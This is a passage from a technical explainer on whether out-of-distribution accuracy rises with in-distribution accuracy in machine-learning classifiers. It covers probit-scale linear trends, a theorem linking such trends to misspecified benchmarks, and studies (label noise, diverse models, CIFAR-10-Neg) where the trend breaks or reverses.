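| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
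| ImageNet (a larger photo collection) | ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of the dataset | 219 | 0.996 |
| Rendered objects, for estimating their pose | The same objects with altered lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

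Changing the hyperparameters, training for longer or adding ID training data moved models along the same line. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, this held even for models trained on 1% of the data. Miller and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which adversarial training, data augmentation and distributionally robust optimization did not improve on ERM for several of these shifts. That fits the DomainBed results, where specialized methods and ERM had nearly the same accuracy.

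### Why the axes are on the probit scale

Miller and colleagues apply the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, $\Phi^{-1}$, to both accuracies before fitting the line. On this probit scale, 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.87% becomes 3. The transformation preserves the ranking of the models but stretches the differences near 100%.

Suppose a shift multiplies every model's probit accuracy by 0.7. A model with 84.1% ID accuracy then scores 75.8% OOD, a loss of 8.3 points. A model with 97.7% scores 91.9%, a loss of 5.8 points, and a model with 99.87% scores 98.2%, a loss of 1.7 points. These models lie on a curve on ordinary axes but on a straight line on probit axes. Miller and colleagues found that straight lines fit their data substantially better after the probit transformation or the similar logit one.

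The scale also suits the two-feature Gaussian example, in which every accuracy was $\Phi$ of some signal-to-noise ratio. The probit transformation recovers that ratio.

### Where the line breaks down

Under some shifts, ID and OOD accuracy showed no linear relationship, most clearly on Camelyon17, the WILDS dataset of tumour slides from different hospitals. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. The variation remained after Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, and strong data augmentation reduced but did not eliminate it. They suggest that images from the same slide or hospital may be so similar that the test set is effectively much smaller than its image count.

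On CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 artificial corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images, the strength of the linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy varied by corruption. It was among the strongest for fog and among the weakest for Gaussian noise, which perturbs each pixel independently. The trend was also less regular on a version of the wildlife dataset with a different ID split.

Not all of these exceptions involve spurious features. Adding noise to a photograph, for example, doesn't reverse any correlation between its background and its label. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) also report in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can fail with noisy data and nuisance features, so its absence can have several causes.

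### A Gaussian explanation

To explain when a line appears, Miller and colleagues use a model like the two-feature Gaussian example, but with many features. In training, an input with label $Y$ has mean $\mu Y$, where $\mu$ is a vector with $d$ entries, and each entry has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. OOD, the mean vector and the noise change to

$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma,$$

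where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1 and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$. Its ID accuracy on the probit scale is $\theta^\top\mu/(\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)$. Substituting the new mean and noise gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{OOD}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{ID}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

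The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The last fraction is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the random direction. Two unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so this cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a classifier's distance from the line is therefore at most

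$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

For 100,000 features, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = \sigma = 1$, this is 0.0043 at the 95% level, or about 0.1 percentage points for a model with accuracy near 84%.

The explanation holds only if the noise in each direction is proportional to the variation already there. Real photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, and independent pixel noise does not follow that pattern. Miller and colleagues tested this by corrupting CIFAR-10 images with noise that had the same covariance as the images. The $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

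A second assumption, which matters more for spurious correlations, is that $\alpha$ weakens every feature's signal by the same proportion and $\Delta$ is unrelated to the features a classifier relies on. A shift from a ward full of treated patients to an emergency room violates both conditions. It removes the signal from one feature, the chest tube, and classifiers rely on that feature because it was useful in training. Miller and colleagues note that an adversary who knows the models could choose $\Delta$ to break the linear trend, but a spurious feature can also break it without an adversary.

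### A survey of 172 shifts

*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) looked for a linear relation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on a larger set of shifts. Its 172 pairs of ID and OOD data came from 36 image datasets and included pairs from PACS, DomainNet, Terra Incognita and WILDS. The researchers trained more than 31,000 networks, each on a single dataset, starting from nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet. They varied the learning rate, the training time, the augmentation and the amount of training data, from ten images per class to the full set, and trained either the whole network or only its last layer.

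They describe four typical patterns. With clip art and sketches in DomainNet, for example, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy along a clear line. With sketches and photos in PACS, networks with almost the same ID accuracy, often near 100%, had very different OOD accuracies, so the points formed a vertical line. With infographics and quick drawings in DomainNet, OOD accuracy stayed near zero even as ID accuracy rose, so the points formed a flat line. With two camera locations in Terra Incognita, the points showed no clear trend.

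A rising line was therefore only one of several patterns, and Wenzel and colleagues present this as a correction to the earlier work. But they never found a falling trend, where better ID models were systematically worse OOD. They conclude that maximizing ID accuracy is still a good strategy, and suggest that accuracy and robustness may rarely trade off unless someone chooses the test set adversarially.

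The average results for the nine architectures support the advice to maximize ID accuracy. DeiT, a type of vision transformer, had the lowest error both ID (10.1%) and OOD (36.4%), and DenseNet had the highest (14.5% and 44.3%). The other seven ranked in nearly the same order on both measures. However, accuracy on other OOD datasets predicted OOD accuracy better than ID accuracy did, so the advice is strongest when no such data are available.

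The study's design also limits what we can conclude from the absence of a falling trend. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on one dataset, and none used a method intended to find invariant features. If networks trained in similar ways rely on similar features, the study may not have included any with lower ID accuracy but higher OOD accuracy.

### Choosing the best ID model

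Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that people have often taken these results as evidence that harmful spurious features are uncommon in practice. That inference is understandable, because if such features were common, some models should gain ID accuracy by using them more heavily and do worse OOD as a result. Thousands of models on many datasets showed little sign of this.

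When ID and OOD accuracy rise together, the practical choice is the model with the highest ID accuracy. For this reason, Baek, Jiang and colleagues, in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, call the pattern a useful tool for model selection. Choosing this way also requires no labelled data from the new domain.

Miller and colleagues were more careful, saying that selecting a model this way works if the line holds for the shifts that matter. They explicitly reject the idea that researchers should only work on ID accuracy. One of their experiments also suggests that a tight line is compatible with some reliance on unstable patterns. They applied ImageNet models to CIFAR-10 and its re-creation without training them on either, and these models formed a different line, closer to the diagonal. Miller and colleagues take this as support for the idea that training on CIFAR-10 biases models towards patterns that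 predict better there than in the re-creation. This bias explains only part of the drop in accuracy, because the re-creation is also harder for current methods.

### A perfect line and a well-specified split

Salaudeen and colleagues instead take the line as a sign that a benchmark is misspecified, and they support this with a theorem about a condition called the correlation property. In the form given in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, with $k$ for the slope, it is

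$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{ID}(f))-k\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{OOD}(f))\right|\le\epsilon \quad \text{for every } f.$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ is the largest allowed distance from the line, measured in probit units of ID accuracy. A positive $k$ means that the two accuracies rise together. Because $k$ multiplies OOD accuracy, the line has slope $1/k$ when OOD accuracy is on the vertical axis.

The theorem is that among shifts with a perfect positive line, where $\epsilon = 0$, the well-specified ones have measure zero. A set of measure zero takes up no room in the space of possibilities, as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. A random point on the paper has zero probability of landing on a given line, even though the line contains infinitely many points. As $\epsilon$ grows, more well-specified shifts can satisfy the property.

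The main idea needs only the two ideal classifiers. Let $g$ be the ID advantage of the ID-optimal classifier over the invariant one, and $h$ its OOD disadvantage, both on the probit scale:

$$g=\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{ID}(f_{ID}))-\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{ID}(f_{inv})),$$
$$h=\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{OOD}(f_{inv}))-\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{OOD}(f_{ID})).$$

By definition, $g$ cannot be negative, and $h$ is positive exactly when the split is well-specified. If both classifiers satisfy the correlation property, then

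$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{ID}(f_{ID})) \le k\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{OOD}(f_{ID}))+\epsilon,$$
$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{ID}(f_{inv})) \ge k\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{OOD}(f_{inv}))-\epsilon.$$

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

$$g+kh\le 2\epsilon.$$

With a perfect positive line, the right-hand side is zero. But $k$ and $h$ are positive on a well-specified split and $g$ is at least zero, so the left-hand side is positive, a contradiction. Intuitively, if higher ID accuracy always comes with higher OOD accuracy, no classifier with lower ID accuracy can have higher OOD accuracy than the best ID classifier.

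With a positive tolerance, a well-specified split is possible only if $g$ is less than $2\epsilon$. For example, at $\epsilon = 0.1$, if the invariant classifier has 84.1% ID accuracy, the ID-optimal classifier must have less than 88.5%. A spurious feature that raises ID accuracy beyond this limit cannot also reduce OOD accuracy while both classifiers stay within $\epsilon$ of the line.

### How loose does the line have to be?

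The two-feature Gaussian example gives a more exact answer. Suppose the core and spurious features are equally good in training ($a = b = 1$), the noise stays the same, and the spurious signal changes from 1 to $m$. For values of $m$ between $-1$ and 1, the smallest tolerance at which every linear classifier without a constant term satisfies the correlation property with a positive slope is

$$\epsilon_{min}=\frac{1-m}{\sqrt{1+m^2}}.$$

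| Spurious signal OOD ($m$) | Smallest tolerance | Split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0 | misspecified |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | misspecified |
| 0.414 | 0.54 | misspecified (tie) |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | well-specified |
| 0 (pure noise) | 1.00 | well-specified |

Every split that fits within a tolerance below 0.54 is misspecified. With a tolerance of 0.75, splits with $m$ between about 0.23 and 0.414 can be well-specified. But even 0.54 is a wide margin, since with a predicted ID accuracy of 84.1%, it allows actual ID accuracies from about 68% to 94%.

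The required tolerance is so large because the property also covers poor classifiers. A classifier that uses only the spurious feature has the same 84.1% ID accuracy as the invariant classifier. At $m = 0.414$, its OOD accuracy is 66.1% while the invariant classifier's is still 84.1%, so no line can pass close to both.

If the core feature stays the same in this example, the line is perfect only when there is no shift at all. If the core feature can change too, a perfect positive line also appears when both features lose the same share of their signal, as with the blurry images. The ID-optimal classifier is then still the best out of distribution, because the relative value of the features has not changed. Miller and colleagues analysed essentially this case, so their explanation of the line agrees with the theorem.

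The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far to generalize. If the property holds tightly for a hospital's future patients, choosing the best ID model is sound advice for those patients, but the model may still be unsafe in an emergency room where the tubes are missing.

### Every classifier, and no intercept

The correlation property used for the theorem is much stricter than an ordinary straight-line fit, because it must hold for every classifier and the line must pass through the origin. Miller and colleagues define the property for a chosen family of models and allow the line to have an intercept.

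The intercept doesn't affect the argument with the two ideal classifiers, because it cancels in the subtraction, but it does affect which datasets have the property. Random guessing among the ten CIFAR-10 classes gives 10% accuracy on any test set, which is $-1.28$ on the probit scale. The only line through that point and the origin is the diagonal, and Miller and colleagues found lines that were not the diagonal. So a dataset pair with an $R^2$ of 0.997 can fail the property as written if the tolerance is too small.

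With two classes, the missing intercept makes little difference. Reversing all of a classifier's answers turns an accuracy of 80% into 20% and changes the sign of its probit accuracy. A line that fits every classifier must also fit every reversed classifier, so its intercept must be within $\epsilon$ of zero.

Covering every classifier is the stricter requirement. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a model's answers with random guesses produces classifiers that fall off the probit line, though nobody would deploy them. Suppose a two-class model has 95% ID and 85% OOD accuracy, and half its answers are replaced with guesses. The mixed model scores 72.5% ID and 67.5% OOD, but a probit line through the original model and the point where both accuracies are 50% predicts 64.7% OOD.

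There is also a gap between the tolerance in the theorem and the correlation that researchers measure. Salaudeen's abstract for a talk at MIT LIDS, a research laboratory, states that under the theorem's conditions "we provably should not observe a strong positive correlation". The tolerance does guarantee a minimum correlation. For a positive slope, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* gives the approximate bound

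$$R \gtrsim 1-\frac{\epsilon}{k s},$$

where $R$ is the correlation and $s$ is the standard deviation of the models' OOD accuracies on the probit scale. But a high correlation does not guarantee a small tolerance, because it also depends on how much the models differ in quality. Suppose $k = 1$ and the points scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.2, unrelated to OOD accuracy. The correlation is 0.78 if $s$ is 0.25 and 0.98 if $s$ is 1. Adding some very weak and very strong models to the plot can raise the correlation without bringing any model closer to the line.

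The argument also requires the invariant classifier to be on the line, but a plot of ordinary ERM models may not include any model like it. If all those models use core and spurious features in similar proportions, they can form a tight rising line even on a split where the invariant classifier would beat them out of distribution.

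## Can the correlation between accuracies mislead about a benchmark?

The shape of a plot of ID against OOD accuracy depends on the models as well as on the data. In the two-feature Gaussian example, the same split can produce a perfect rising line with one set of models and a falling curve with another.

### One split, two trends

Suppose the spurious feature has signal $b = 1$ in training and becomes pure noise OOD ($m = 0$), and nothing else changes. The invariant classifier then has the higher OOD accuracy no matter how strong the core feature is, so the split is well-specified.

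Each model predicts from the sign of $C + tS$, where $t$ is the weight it gives the spurious feature relative to the core one. Models can also differ in how well they extract the core feature from the raw image. One network may find the edge of the lung more reliably than another, which amounts to a larger core signal $a$. The two probit accuracies are then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{ID}) = \frac{a+t}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{OOD}) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}.$$

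Suppose first that all the models have $t = 1$ and differ only in $a$, from 0.5 to 2. The two probits then always differ by 0.707, so the points lie exactly on a rising line. The weakest model scores 85.6% ID and 63.8% OOD, and the strongest scores 98.3% and 92.1%. Among these models, better ID accuracy means better OOD accuracy. But each would do better OOD if it ignored the spurious feature, and the strongest would go from 92.1% to 97.7%.

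Now suppose that all the models have $a = 1$ and differ only in $t$.

| Weight on the spurious feature ($t$) | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (invariant classifier) | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 88.7% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| 1 (ID-optimal classifier) | 92.1% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 91.0% | 67.3% |

As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the ID probit rises from 1 to 1.414 and the OOD probit falls from 1 to 0.707. The trade-off gets steeper: the first 4.6 points of ID accuracy gained lower OOD accuracy by 0.7 points, while the last 1.1 points lower it by 5.4. Near the ID-optimal classifier, small changes in $t$ hardly affect ID accuracy, because it is at its maximum, but they still affect OOD accuracy. The models with $t = 0.5$ and $t = 2$ have the same ID accuracy but differ by 14 points OOD. If a researcher tunes every model for ID accuracy before plotting it, the points will fall close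 to a vertical line and the plot won't show the trade-off.

Real collections of models differ in both respects. The gap between the two probits is $s = t/\sqrt{1+t^2}$, which is what the spurious feature adds to a model's ID score, so across any set of models

$$\text{Cov}(\text{ID},\text{OOD}) = \text{Var}(\text{OOD}) + \text{Cov}(\text{OOD}, s).$$

The first term is positive and grows as the models differ more in quality. The second is negative if models that rely more on the spurious feature do worse OOD. If $a$ is spread evenly between 0.5 and 2 and $t$ independently between 0 and 1, the correlation is 0.86. If $a$ varies only between 0.9 and 1.1, with the same split and the same range of $t$, the correlation falls to −0.53.

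The models that Miller and colleagues plotted differed greatly in quality, which raises the correlation regardless of how the models use spurious features. But these differences probably can't explain an $R^2$ of 0.99 on their own, since a correlation of 0.86 gives an $R^2$ of only 0.75. With an $R^2$ as high as 0.99, either the models rely on the harmful feature to nearly the same degree or there is no such feature.

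### Why the theorem still holds

These examples do not contradict the theorem about perfect positive lines, because the theorem covers every classifier and the family with $t = 1$ leaves out the invariant one. At $a = 1$, the rising line would predict 61.5% OOD accuracy for a model with the invariant classifier's ID accuracy, but the invariant classifier actually reaches 84.1%, so the points would no longer all lie on the line if it were added to the plot.

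Salaudeen and colleagues state that accuracy on the line disappears when a split meets their conditions. To use this as a test on a limited set of trained models, a researcher must also assume that the models differ enough in how much they rely on spurious features. The theorem gives no way to check that assumption, and a tight correlation between accuracies could be a sign that the assumption is false.

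Pooling different kinds of model can also change the correlation. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) compares ordinary image classifiers with vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. Within either group, ImageNet accuracy predicts OOD accuracy well on most of the paper's test sets. The vision-language models have lower ImageNet accuracy but can generalize better, so the correlation weakens when the two groups are pooled. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard classifiers tend to get wrong, the $R^2$ drops to 0.

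The Gaussian example can reproduce this too. One family has $t = 1$ and $a$ between 1.5 and 2, and an equally large family of invariant models has a slightly weaker core signal, between 1.25 and 1.75. Each family forms a perfect rising line, but the correlation across both families is −0.29.

### Training more varied models

Wenzel and colleagues found no falling trend in any of their 172 pairs of datasets. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) show in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that falling trends do occur on standard datasets. They argue that earlier studies missed these trends by looking at a biased selection of models.

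Their main example is Camelyon17, the tumour slides from different hospitals. They took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained from different random seeds. They froze each network and retrained only its last layer, a linear classifier, using ten new seeds and between one and ten epochs (passes through the training data). This gave 1,000 ERM models.

To find models that ordinary training would rarely produce, they also trained linear classifiers $g_1, \dots, g_{24}$ in parallel, adding a diversity term to the usual classification loss:

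$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h).$$

Here $h$ is the frozen network's description of image $x$, and $\nabla_h g_i(h)$ measures how sensitive the $i$-th classifier's top score is to each part of that description. The dot product is large when two classifiers respond to the same features, so minimizing it pushes them to use different features. Training this way with $\lambda = 10$ produced another 24,000 models.

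Teney and colleagues plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy separately for each of the ten frozen networks. In nearly all the plots, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose among ERM models trained for different numbers of epochs, but these models covered such a narrow range of ID accuracy that the trend is easy to miss. The diverse models covered a much wider range, which made the trend obvious and showed that OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy, then peaked and declined. The overall correlation therefore depends on how many models lie on each side of the peak. The pattern was clearer for some networks than for others.

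They then showed how easily this pattern disappears by replotting the same ERM models, keeping only those trained for ten epochs and putting all ten networks on one plot. The result was a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported. The frozen networks differ greatly in OOD accuracy for reasons unrelated to the last layer. The plot for one covers OOD accuracies from 65% to 90%, and another's covers 45% to 70%. In a pooled plot, these differences hide the smaller ones between epochs.

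This may not fully explain the results of Wenzel and colleagues, because they varied training time. But they also compared nine architectures, and pooling architectures can hide a trend just as pooling seeds can. Teney and colleagues also cite evidence that convolutional networks and vision transformers fail in similar ways despite their very different designs, so using many architectures does not guarantee varied behaviour.

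Their other explanation is model selection. Many studies keep only the models with the best ID accuracy, which excludes any model that gives up some ID accuracy to do better OOD. They cite the paper on Spawrious, a benchmark about spurious correlations, which reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy after tuning every method to 98–99% ID accuracy. On a plot of OOD against ID accuracy, such models can only form a thin vertical slice. DomainBed's training-domain tuning has the same effect, so its ties between ERM and other methods may partly result from discarding those models.

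### Five more datasets

Teney and colleagues also tested five datasets that they chose without knowing what pattern to expect. They used standard training methods without the diversity term, repeated each experiment with ten seeds and plotted accuracy after every epoch.

| Dataset | Task | OOD test | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild-Time preprints | Assign abstracts to 172 subject categories | Another time period | Clear trade-off, both within and across methods |
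| Waterbirds | Tell two kinds of bird apart | Worst group of bird and background | Falling |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Worst group of label and topic | Trade-off after training the whole network, almost none after training the last layer only |
| Wild-Time yearbook | Classify portraits as male or female | Another time period | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off at the highest accuracies |
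| Wild-Time hospital records | Predict readmission | Another time period | Mostly rising |

Four of the five datasets show some trade-off, but some are weaker evidence than others that spurious features do harm. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the OOD score is worst-group accuracy. Some of the methods rebalance the training data to help small groups, often lowering average accuracy, so a trade-off across methods is unsurprising. On the preprints, some subjects may have become more popular, and a model that had learned the old frequencies of the 172 categories would then gain ID accuracy and lose OOD accuracy without using any spurious feature of the text. The trade-off on the yearbook photos is small, although it occurs in the accuracy range of the best models.

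Camelyon17 is more persuasive because the shift is a real change of hospital and the score is ordinary accuracy, but nobody identified the feature responsible. The trade-off also applies only to linear classifiers on those frozen networks. Teney and colleagues note that the best published methods for Camelyon17 use additional knowledge about the task and exceed the highest ID and OOD accuracies of these linear classifiers.

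They add a theorem for linear regression showing how a spurious feature can create such a trade-off. As a minimal example, let $Y = X + \varepsilon$, where $X$ is the core feature and $\varepsilon$ has variance 1, and let the spurious feature be $Y$ plus noise whose variance is 1 in training and $\alpha^2$ OOD. A model that uses only $X$ has a mean squared error of 1 in both domains. Adding the spurious feature lowers the training error to 0.5 but makes the OOD error $0.25 + 0.25\alpha^2$, which is greater than 1 when $\alpha^2 > 3$.

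The two groups of researchers use similar terms for different things, which can confuse anyone who reads both. Teney and colleagues use "misspecification" to describe a training objective that conflicts with OOD accuracy, which produces a falling line. Salaudeen and colleagues apply their term to the benchmark, and call it well-specified when spurious features cause that conflict.

### Wrong labels in the training data

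Out-of-distribution accuracy can fall as in-distribution accuracy rises even without a spurious correlation. Sanyal and colleagues studied models that fit all their training labels, including wrong ones, as large networks often do.

Suppose that one feature determines the true label and hundreds of others, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features, carry no information about it. The informative feature can't account for a wrong label, so a model that has to fit a mislabeled example must put some weight on nuisance features that happen to distinguish that example. These weights may barely reduce accuracy on new ID data. But if the nuisance features all shift in a direction that the model is sensitive to, the small errors add up.

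Their theorem makes this precise for a linear classifier with weights $\hat w$ and a shift that leaves the informative features alone. Let $K$ be the number of nuisance features with non-zero weight. The theorem has three conditions:

1. The sizes of those $K$ weights all lie between $\tau$ and $M$.
2. The average shift $\nu$ works against the weights, so that $-\sum_i \hat w_i\nu_i \ge \gamma\sum_i|\hat w_i|$ for some positive $\gamma$, where both sums run over the $K$ features.
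3. The classifier's score for inputs that it labels positive is never above some value $c$, and $c \le \tau\gamma K$.

If the features shift independently with a random spread of at most $\sigma$ (technically, a sub-Gaussian parameter), the probability that the shift changes a positive answer to a negative one is at least

$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{K(\tau\gamma-c/K)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right).$$

For example, if every nuisance weight has size 0.1, with $\gamma = 0.25$, $c = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the shift flips at least 67.5% of the positive answers when there are 100 nuisance features and at least 98.2% when there are 200.

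More training data can make this worse, because a larger dataset with the same share of wrong labels contains more of them to memorize. In a simulation with one informative feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels, larger training sets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. When all the labels were correct, larger training sets raised both accuracies.

The simulation guarantees the second condition artificially. For each trained model, Sanyal and colleagues shifted the nuisance features by 0.25 against the signs of that model's own weights. Each model therefore had its own OOD data, designed to lower its accuracy, whereas a benchmark uses the same test data for every model. When they turned the shift towards a right angle with the weights, the correlation moved back towards positive. They argue that an exact right angle is unlikely in practice and that a slight misalignment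 is enough. But in Miller and colleagues' explanation of the rising line, a random shift is nearly perpendicular to any given model's weights. Something must therefore align the shift against many models' weights at once, and a shared spurious feature is an obvious candidate.

### Digits and satellite images

The image experiments combine wrong labels with a spurious correlation. Sanyal and colleagues trained small networks of different widths on a version of ColoredMNIST until the networks fitted every training label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were wrong.

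Wrong labels can also change whether the ColoredMNIST split is well-specified. In the standard recipe, colour agrees with the final label, whether or not that label is wrong, 85% of the time in training. With no flipped labels, the digit's shape fully determines the label, so colour is redundant and the split is misspecified. When more than 15% of labels are flipped, colour predicts the label better than shape does, and the split becomes well-specified. Sanyal and colleagues used different colour rates, so their threshold differs, but adding noise can still change both the split and what the networks memorize. Their ColoredMNIST results do not separate the two effects.

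Their experiment with satellite images does more to separate them. They used a modified version of Functional Map of the World, in which the task is to identify what an image contains, such as a wind farm or a tunnel opening. In 90% of the training images, the type of object matched the region of the world according to a fixed pairing. The OOD images were from the original dataset, without this pairing, and from a later period. Sanyal and colleagues trained about 400 networks, varying the architecture, width, learning rate and regularization, and compared four situations:

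- With wrong labels introduced at a rate of 50%, networks that fitted every training label showed a negative correlation between ID and OOD accuracy.
- With clean labels, networks that fitted every training label showed a positive correlation.
- With the same noisy labels, networks that did not fit all of them showed a positive correlation, though a weaker one than with clean labels. These networks were narrower, more strongly regularized or stopped early.
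- With noisy labels but no pairing of regions and objects, the correlation was close to zero.

In this experiment, then, neither wrong labels nor the spurious correlation was enough to produce a falling line without the other.

The clean-label result matters most for the proposed test. These networks were trained on data in which the region was a strong clue to the label and tested on data without that pairing, yet their out-of-distribution accuracy still rose with their in-distribution accuracy. Two explanations are consistent with this plot. An accurately labelled image of a wind farm may leave so little doubt that the region adds nothing, in which case the spurious feature is redundant and the split is misspecified. Or all the networks may have used the region to a similar extent, as in the Gaussian family with $t = 1$.

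In the third situation, the correlation can change sign even though the data stay the same. A benchmark designer who stopped training early would see a rising line and conclude that the benchmark is misspecified, while one who trained to the end would see a falling line and not draw that conclusion.

### A test set selected for failure

Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, built a test set on which better models do worse. They looked at individual images instead of whole datasets. For each image $z$, let $A_z(p)$ be the share of models with overall accuracy $p$ that classify it correctly. Usually this share rises with $p$, but for some images it falls over part of the range. They measured the total fall with the score

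$$\int_0^1 \max\left\{0, -\frac{dA_z(p)}{dp}\right\}dp,$$

which is zero if $A_z$ never decreases. An image that 90% of weak models and only 30% of strong ones get right, with a steady decline in between, has a score of 0.6.

They started with the test images of CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. To remove mislabelled and ambiguous images, they kept only those that CLIP, a large vision-language model, classified correctly after further training on CIFAR-10. They then trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, scored every remaining image and took the 100 highest-scoring images in each class. These 1,000 images are called CIFAR-10-Neg.

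When a model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 60% to 80%, its accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg falls by about 20 points. Kaplun and colleagues chose the images for this property, so the result for ResNet-18 is not surprising. But accuracy also fell for DenseNet-121, which they had not used to select the images, so the effect is not limited to one type of network.

Miller and colleagues had found an almost perfect positive linear correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on CINIC-10 as a whole, with an $R^2$ of 0.991. The two accuracies can therefore be positively correlated over an entire test set even if they are negatively correlated on a subset of it. Salaudeen and colleagues later searched for such subsets in other benchmarks.

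Spurious features are a less certain explanation for the decline. Kaplun and colleagues give the example of an ImageNet photograph of a Dalmatian with a soccer ball. Only the more accurate models recognize the ball, and it leads them away from the correct label, "Dalmatian". These models are marked wrong because they have learned more about the world. The CLIP filter should have removed most images that are ambiguous in this way from CIFAR-10-Neg, but no one has identified a shared feature that misleads the stronger models on the remaining images.

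Pretraining reverses the trend on the same 1,000 images. Networks with the same two architectures, trained first on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10, showed a strong positive correlation between accuracy on CIFAR-10 and accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg. These networks played no part in choosing the images. CLIP also showed a strong positive correlation, but its results are partly a product of the filter.

### What the correlation is evidence for

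A strong positive correlation is good evidence of misspecification when the plot includes models that differ substantially in how much they use the suspected feature. If the feature is known, a researcher can produce such models by removing it from some of the training data or by upweighting examples in which it predicts the wrong label. If these models still fall on the same rising line as the ERM models, that is much more informative than another hundred ERM models. When nobody knows which features are spurious, as with tumour slides, training with a diversity term like the one Teney and colleagues used is a reasonable substitute, but it may not produce a model close to the invariant classifier.

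A strong negative correlation between ID and OOD accuracy shows that choosing the model with the best ID accuracy is a bad policy for that test and those models. That is reason enough to stop using ID accuracy for selection, whether the cause is a spurious feature, memorized labels or a change in how common each class is.

ID and OOD accuracy can be negatively correlated even when the invariant classifier does worse OOD than classifiers that use the spurious feature. Suppose that in the Gaussian example, with $a = b = 1$, the spurious feature becomes twice as strong OOD ($m = 2$). As the weight $t$ on the spurious feature rises from 1 to 2, ID accuracy falls from 92.1% to 91.0% and OOD accuracy rises from 98.3% to 98.7%. The correlation is negative because the models that do best OOD use the spurious feature more than the ID-optimal classifier does. The invariant classifier scores only 84.1%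 OOD, so the split is misspecified.

Finding the cause of a falling line requires changing the data, as Sanyal and colleagues did when they removed the pairing of regions and objects. If the line flattens without the suspected correlation but still falls when the labels are clean, the spurious feature is probably responsible. In their experiment, the line flattened without the pairing but rose with clean labels, so the spurious feature was only part of the cause.

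Salaudeen and colleagues report that most of the leading datasets show accuracy on the line, "suggesting they are misspecified". The strength of this evidence for a particular dataset depends on how varied the tested models were.

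## Which existing benchmarks are well-specified?

Only a few popular benchmarks are well-specified, according to an audit by Salaudeen and colleagues. Under their theorem, a well-specified split should not show accuracy on the line, a positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, but they found it in most of the datasets they examined. According to Stanford HAI, the audit covered image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, plus CivilComments, a text dataset of about 2 million comments from news sites.

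Stanford HAI also treats any benchmark without accuracy on the line as well-specified. That doesn't follow from the theorem, because the line can be absent for other reasons, such as noisy data.

The conclusions about the photograph, tissue slide and comment datasets are also indirect, because nobody knows the invariant classifier's accuracy on them. The evidence is a correlation across whichever models the researchers happened to train. Artificial datasets allow a second check, because we know exactly how the spurious feature changes in them.

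### Measured correlations

In the follow-up paper on aggregation, Salaudeen and colleagues report correlations for several complete test sets. They trained 710 to 4,200 models per dataset, using more than 35 architectures. The image models ranged from AlexNet (2012) to vision transformers, and the text models included BERT and GPT-2. Some models started from pretrained weights and others from scratch, but all the models for a given split had the same training data.

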